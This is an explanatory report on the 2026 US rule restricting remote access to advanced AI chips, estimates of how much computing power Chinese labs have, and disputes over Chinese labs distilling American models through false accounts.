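**Linked sites.** BIS adds up the computing power of separate sites when applying the threshold if they share resources and workloads and copy data between them as one system, even if the connection is only digital. It does not combine sites just because the same company owns them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

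**Customer checks.** A chip seller must now find out who rents computing power from the data centre it supplies. It must obtain the data centre's screening records, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the renters. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold includes computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one.

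The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies to pass the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Sellers that ship chips without a licence must warn their customers of this.

**Existing data centres.** A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. According to AnJie Broad, the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Chips already on their way to a data centre on 19 November could still arrive under the old rules until 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

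**Recommender systems.** Data centres do not need a licence for computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. The exemption does not cover systems that generate content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance use recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a security threat than advanced AI models. Compliance will be difficult to check because the same chips can also train language models.

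The rule does not cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States. National Law Review points out that these chips have not been exported, because they never left the country. A Chinese lab could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule, though other restrictions might apply.

### Five more countries and contract chipmakers

Sellers already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted to forbidden users. The requirement applies to all customers, so a seller would generally need a licence to send a single H100 server to a university in Bangkok, even if no Chinese company would use it.

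Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. An American cloud company could expand its data centre in Johor without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor there would need one. Both would still have to follow the remote-access rule. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved companies.

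The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories. Chipmakers such as TSMC already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless the designer had approval or the chipmaker could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers from China, the five newly added countries and certain others.

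At the same time, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the provision that extends American controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS previously did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It had advised companies that the service "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. Congress had not passed the bill by the time BIS issued the rule, so critics can argue that BIS has claimed a power it had recently asked Congress to give it.

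For new sales, BIS can defend the new restriction because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports of goods, and the restriction formally applies to chips, not to the rental service. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows that they will go into something dangerous, such as a missile, and it can argue that a data centre serving Chinese labs is also a dangerous use. The regulations also treat a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a transfer that may need a licence, which helps BIS control chips in data centres that start serving Chinese companies later.

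Its case looks weaker for data centres that were already serving those companies. An operator that keeps using the same chips for the same customers has not exported anything or changed their use. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt operators from. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that carry on without a licence risk "future export restrictions" under the rule. Many operators would probably comply however a court ruled, because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips.

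The 2023 headquarters test applied to chips "for an entity" based in China, which most companies took to mean chips that a Chinese company bought or received. In the explanation it published with the rule, BIS says the phrase has always included chips in a data centre where a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of the total computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

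The older test and the new threshold can give different results. A data centre that rents all of its 200 H100s to Alibaba has a total TPP of about 3.2 million, far below the new limit, but BIS would say it needed a licence from the start because Alibaba is its only user. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 20,000 H100s to Chinese companies passes the older test because they use only 5% of its chips, but it exceeds the new limit because those 1,000 chips have a total TPP of 15.8 million.

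National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, since companies had spent years building businesses around what appeared to be a legal service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS's earlier advice on renting and its attempt to get a new law both support the companies' position. But the phrase "for an entity" can reasonably cover chips that someone else buys on a Chinese company's behalf, and a data centre built for one Chinese tenant comes close to that. The 50% threshold is harder to find in the wording of the 2023 rule.

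The rule would be difficult to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. Companies could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the powers Congress gave it. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. A similar law passed by the next Congress could settle the question for the future, but not necessarily whether the companies had broken the law before 2026.

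### Who objects, and why

Data centre operators and their lenders have the most immediate complaint. Dechert warns that a refused or delayed licence could hold up a project, reduce its revenue and lower the value of the chips that secure its loans. Operators in the five newly added countries are also at a disadvantage to American cloud companies. Their governments may also object, especially because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions and tighter controls.

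The new rules for contract chipmakers also affect chip designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight says that designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" because of where they are headquartered, even if they have no Chinese customers. They therefore face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status.

Nvidia has argued for years that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but Chinese labs that move their software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia even if Washington later relaxes the rules. Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built its own chips anyway, and that Huawei can't yet make enough good chips to replace the ones the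 controls keep out.

China regards the controls as an abuse of American power and filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States has treated them as a national security matter that trade judges should not decide.

The American government appears to have been divided over the November rule. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Members of Congress who want stricter controls also have reasons to be dissatisfied, since BIS can still grant licences to serve Chinese labs and the rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

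BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are counted to be among the main subjects. The deadline for existing data centres is four weeks later, so operators may have to decide whether to drop their Chinese customers before they know if BIS will change either rule.

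## How Chinese labs get computing power under the controls

Chinese labs get computing power in four ways. They use American chips they bought legally, chips smuggled into China, chips designed in China, and chips they rent in other countries. The November rule restricts this renting.

To add these up, researchers convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as 0.15, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.3. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the total from all four sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

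### American chips bought legally

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have legally bought American chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is its firmest figure because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts that show roughly how much they sell in China.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Estimated number bought | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
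| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The A100 count is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, whereas it made the A800, H800 and H20 for China. H20s make up almost half the total.

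Labs can keep using these stockpiles for years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in *The H20 Problem* that DeepSeek could buy such chips legally because the restrictions came late. It also thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably broke separate American limits on chips for Chinese supercomputers.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip could have renewed the stockpile. In December 2025, after President Trump agreed to allow the sales, Nvidia told Chinese customers it planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips by mid-February, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, a Croatian report based on Reuters. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

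Beijing was less willing to allow the imports. Officials asked the large internet companies how many H200s they needed and considered approving imports only if the companies also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By November several of these companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

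In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed sales to Chinese customers of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Its total data centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, according to Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times.

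The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would provide more computing power than all the American chips that Chinese companies had legally bought before them. But that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters, many of the chips were still unsold, or the count is too high.

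Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips even before the company stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials took offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly raising security concerns about them. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly accused large AI users who refused Chinese chips of being traitors.

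In 2026, Beijing probably did more than Washington to keep H200s away from Chinese labs. China gave up a lot of computing power as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The labs can't rely on legal purchases because both governments have to agree. Meanwhile, the chips they already have fall further behind each new Nvidia generation.

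### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total computing power and roughly what xAI had at the time.

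Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators and journalists had noticed only about a quarter of the trade. Epoch based that share partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud come to light. This gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. Second, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips inside China by the number each probably sold, for a total of about 700,000.

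Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion, and allege specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counted the difference as possibly smuggled. If those chips turn out to be elsewhere outside China, the total from known allegations would fall by about 40%.

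Other estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's second estimate also uses the CNAS method, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would affect all three.

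China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

It is harder to tell which labs use smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so reporters have found dozens of vendors. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough for a university or a small company, but training a flagship model takes thousands of chips in one place. The most direct allegation about a leading lab came in December 2025, when The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model.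 Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, according to Epoch. A lab would also struggle to plan a year of training around them, because a prosecution can cut off a supplier without warning.

### Rented chips abroad

A lab in Beijing that rented chips in Malaysia sent its code and training data to the data centre, ran the training remotely and copied the weights home. As companies built data centres to serve such customers, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

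Nobody has a firm figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rented. ChinaTalk considers rented and Chinese-made chips the two largest parts of the total. Subtracting its figures for legal purchases and smuggling leaves about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for both combined. However, ChinaTalk names remote access as one of its two biggest uncertainties.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reported. Some of the loss would come from local customers in the newly restricted countries, but the forecast suggests that Chinese demand abroad was far larger than the licensed sales to China. Kress said the rules would not affect Nvidia's total revenue because other buyers were waiting.

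Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In November The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, where the American rule also applies.

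Some Chinese groups may also have bought chips for their own overseas subsidiaries. Tolomia (2026) reports in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that a single unnamed supply-chain source told Reuters this route had supplied hundreds of thousands of chips in about a year, before BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

### The Megaspeed case

Investigators suspect that Megaspeed's business involved smuggling as well as rental. By late 2025 the company had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reported that internal documents reviewed by Reuters list contracts worth $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025.

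Some of the largest contracts involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If every system was a 72-chip rack of the kind Megaspeed advertises, the two entries would cover about 76,000 chips, the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s. The entries may overlap, since both changed an existing agreement.

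In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, also pledged computer equipment to Apex, a Megaspeed customer, as security in case it failed to meet its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to gain from the allegation because it had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall. If a Chinese company pays for the chips in advance and can claim the equipment when the supplier defaults, the arrangement starts to look more like a purchase than a rental.

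A separate allegation is that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Its subsidiary Speedmatrix imported hardware worth $4.6 billion between December 2024 and December 2025, and unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the processors were sent on to China, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Indonesian police who raided a local subsidiary in 2026 reportedly found racks without their processors. Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one and is checking with customs whether any chips left the country, according to *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

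Nvidia found no evidence of diversion in its own inquiry, although it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. The documents Reuters saw do not identify who ultimately used the computing power or show that anyone shipped hardware to China. On 23 November 2026 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

The rental and smuggling allegations cannot both be true of the same chips at the same time. Nvidia could account for 86,000 processors, which is consistent with a large rental business, and the smuggling allegation mostly concerns the other 50,000. Washington can act against either arrangement because the operators need Nvidia's approval and American-made goods to expand, so American rules can cut off rented computing power faster than any other source.

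### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei expects its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's, which would equal about 23 million.

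The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to start shipping at the end of 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, and there the B300 is only twice as fast, at 8,000 gigabytes per second compared with 4,000. If the 950DT costs half as much as the B300, as Epoch assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

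Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack at full speed, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 across 16 racks. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due to connect 8,192. At half an H100 each, these chips would equal about 4,100 H100s, or about 17 racks of B300s. Links between distant chips will be slower than those between neighbours because Huawei cannot give thousands of chips full-speed connections to one another. Performance will depend on whether Huawei's software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge this.

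Memory is the most immediate limit on output. Epoch's estimate for 2026 assumes this mix:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

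About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may even be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it.

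Some chips counted as domestic also contain processors made abroad. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies made by TSMC. The Institute for Progress says that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI work, sometimes in violation of American rules.

Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make its AI chips. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, and produces more defective chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, nevertheless estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it made nothing else, so memory would run short first. UDN reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,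 told investors that advanced manufacturing capacity was the main shortage for 2026 to 2028, and that the shortage would probably ease within five years. He estimated that Chinese chips were two years behind American ones, whereas Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Software is the other weakness. Developers have to adapt their code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs now have a strong reason to fix these faults, which could make the software improve faster than the chips.

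### Which models trained on Chinese chips

News reports often confuse running a model on Chinese chips with training it on them. Nobody can tell from the published weights which chips a lab used for training, so the evidence comes from company statements and leaks.

DeepSeek V4 is the best-known example. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model before its release in April 2026. Huawei's systems could run it from the first day. That is good evidence that V4 runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. The allegation that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, if true, would suggest that it trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

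There has been similar confusion about Z.ai's GLM models. In January 2026 Z.ai and Huawei announced that GLM-Image, an image generator, had been trained entirely on Ascend chips. When Z.ai released GLM-5, a much larger language model, the following month, many websites said the same of it. Z.ai's launch material listed Huawei and other Chinese chips as hardware for running GLM-5, not for training it.

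| Model | Runs on Chinese chips | Trained on Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Yes | Yes, according to Huawei |
| GLM-Image | Yes | Yes, according to Z.ai and Huawei |
| GLM-5 | Yes | Not established |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | Not established |
| MiniMax M4 | Yes | No |
| Next DeepSeek and Qwen flagships | Not yet released | Reportedly under way |

Huawei says it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. If that is accurate, large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, but Huawei's engineers had an advantage that other labs lack. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at the level of the leading Western developers.

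### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, ownership at the end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, supply from 2022 to June 2026 | New chips by country, including those China makes | About 10% |
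| ChinaTalk | All four sources, including chips rented abroad | About an eighth |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters by location | 15% |

The lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Adding smuggled chips, which Epoch puts at about 3% of the world's total, would raise it to roughly 8%. The 15% estimate comes from an older Epoch AI count of clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's, UDN reported. If the United States had 72% of the world's total, China would have about 10%.

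The American share of new supply grew from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China received about 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. These figures are based on where chips went, so a server in Malaysia that Alibaba rents counts as Malaysian.

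ChinaTalk checked its total with a second estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese companies would need. This also came to 2.8 million, but the match depends on an assumption about how many chips were in use. The analyst, Nick Corvino, calculated that China needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents for training and inference, then assumed that 20% of the country's chips were working at any moment. If 30% were working, the total would be about 1.9 million, and with 10% it would be 5.6 million. ChinaTalk gives that whole range as plausible.

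Chinese official figures are similar to ChinaTalk's. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on an official's speech. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur. But these totals cover only chips inside China, while ChinaTalk's also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the similarity does not confirm either number.

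Much less is known about individual labs, because Chinese developers do not publish how many chips they own or rent. Chinese companies together owned less computing power at the end of 2025 than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, which SpaceX owns. It estimates that Horinger could reach 141,000 in early 2028. Corvino estimates that all dedicated training in China used about 128,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what xAI alone had for all purposes at the end of 2025. His figure depends on guesses about how often labs train and how large their models are, so a single lab's share of it could easily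 be several times too high or too low.

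## Training on the outputs of American models

American officials and AI companies say Chinese labs get more from their limited computing power by training on the answers of Claude, GPT and other American models. Engineers call this distillation. A lab sends prompts to a capable "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to give similar answers.

### What distillation saves and what it cannot supply

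Most of the saving in computation comes in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successes, which takes a lot of computation when it rarely succeeds. Suppose a model like MiniMax's M4 solves a hard programming task once in 100 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Producing one success takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training on a 10,000-token solution that a teacher model has already written takes about 4 × 10¹⁵, or 3% as much. The saving shrinks as the student model improves, because it needs fewer attempts to succeed.

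A teacher model can also write practice tasks and grade the student model's answers, which labs otherwise pay programmers, lawyers and scientists to do. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide most of their models' raw reasoning from customers.

Distillation can't replace pretraining, which gives the student its general knowledge and grasp of language. Anthropic has attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, the most it has attributed to any one lab. If each contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, an illustrative figure, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run. A lab that distils still needs thousands of chips, which is why Moonshot rents them abroad. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House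 science adviser, accepted in an April 2026 memo that the copies do not match the full abilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Why these cases are disputed

Leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. DeepSeek, for example, published small models, built on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on the answers of its own R1 model. Most providers, however, forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing products, according to The Decoder. American copyright law does not protect text that a machine writes without a human author, so a provider's clearest legal claim is usually for breach of contract.

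Chinese labs are accused of more than training on the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to users in China, and Anthropic says the labs got access through networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. That would be fraud whether or not training on the outputs is legal. The accusers also say the labs used the models far more than research or product testing would need.

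The American firms have a weaker moral case against the Chinese labs because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mocked these companies for complaining about data theft. The firms' own conduct has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs used false accounts.

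### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, although DeepSeek had claimed that figure only for V3's final training run.

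The advisory's account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out later. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later updates, but they cannot explain the results that drove down Nvidia's share price in January 2025.

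The agencies said the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence that the state had directed anything.

The advisory is not fully independent of the companies' accusations either. For example, its claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release had already appeared in Anthropic's February disclosure. The agencies also have an interest in the outcome. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that distillation could "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The NSA argued that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to mount cyberattacks,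 according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

### Anthropic's count

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February 2026 it accused three labs of using about 24,000 false accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five labs that total about 190 million exchanges.

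| Lab | February 2026 count | September 2026 count | Period of the September count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure given | |

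The table doesn't show which lab used Claude most intensively, because the periods differ. An exchange is not the same as a training example, since Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their training systems.

Outsiders cannot check the counts because Anthropic holds the logs. The company says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", but it competes with the labs it accuses and wants Washington to act against them. In June it took its case against Alibaba to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. At that time it counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure is much larger, either because the traffic surged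 or because Anthropic had traced more accounts to Alibaba.

### OpenAI and Kimi K3

In late 2024, Microsoft noticed accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's API. The two companies blocked the accounts, The Decoder reported. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

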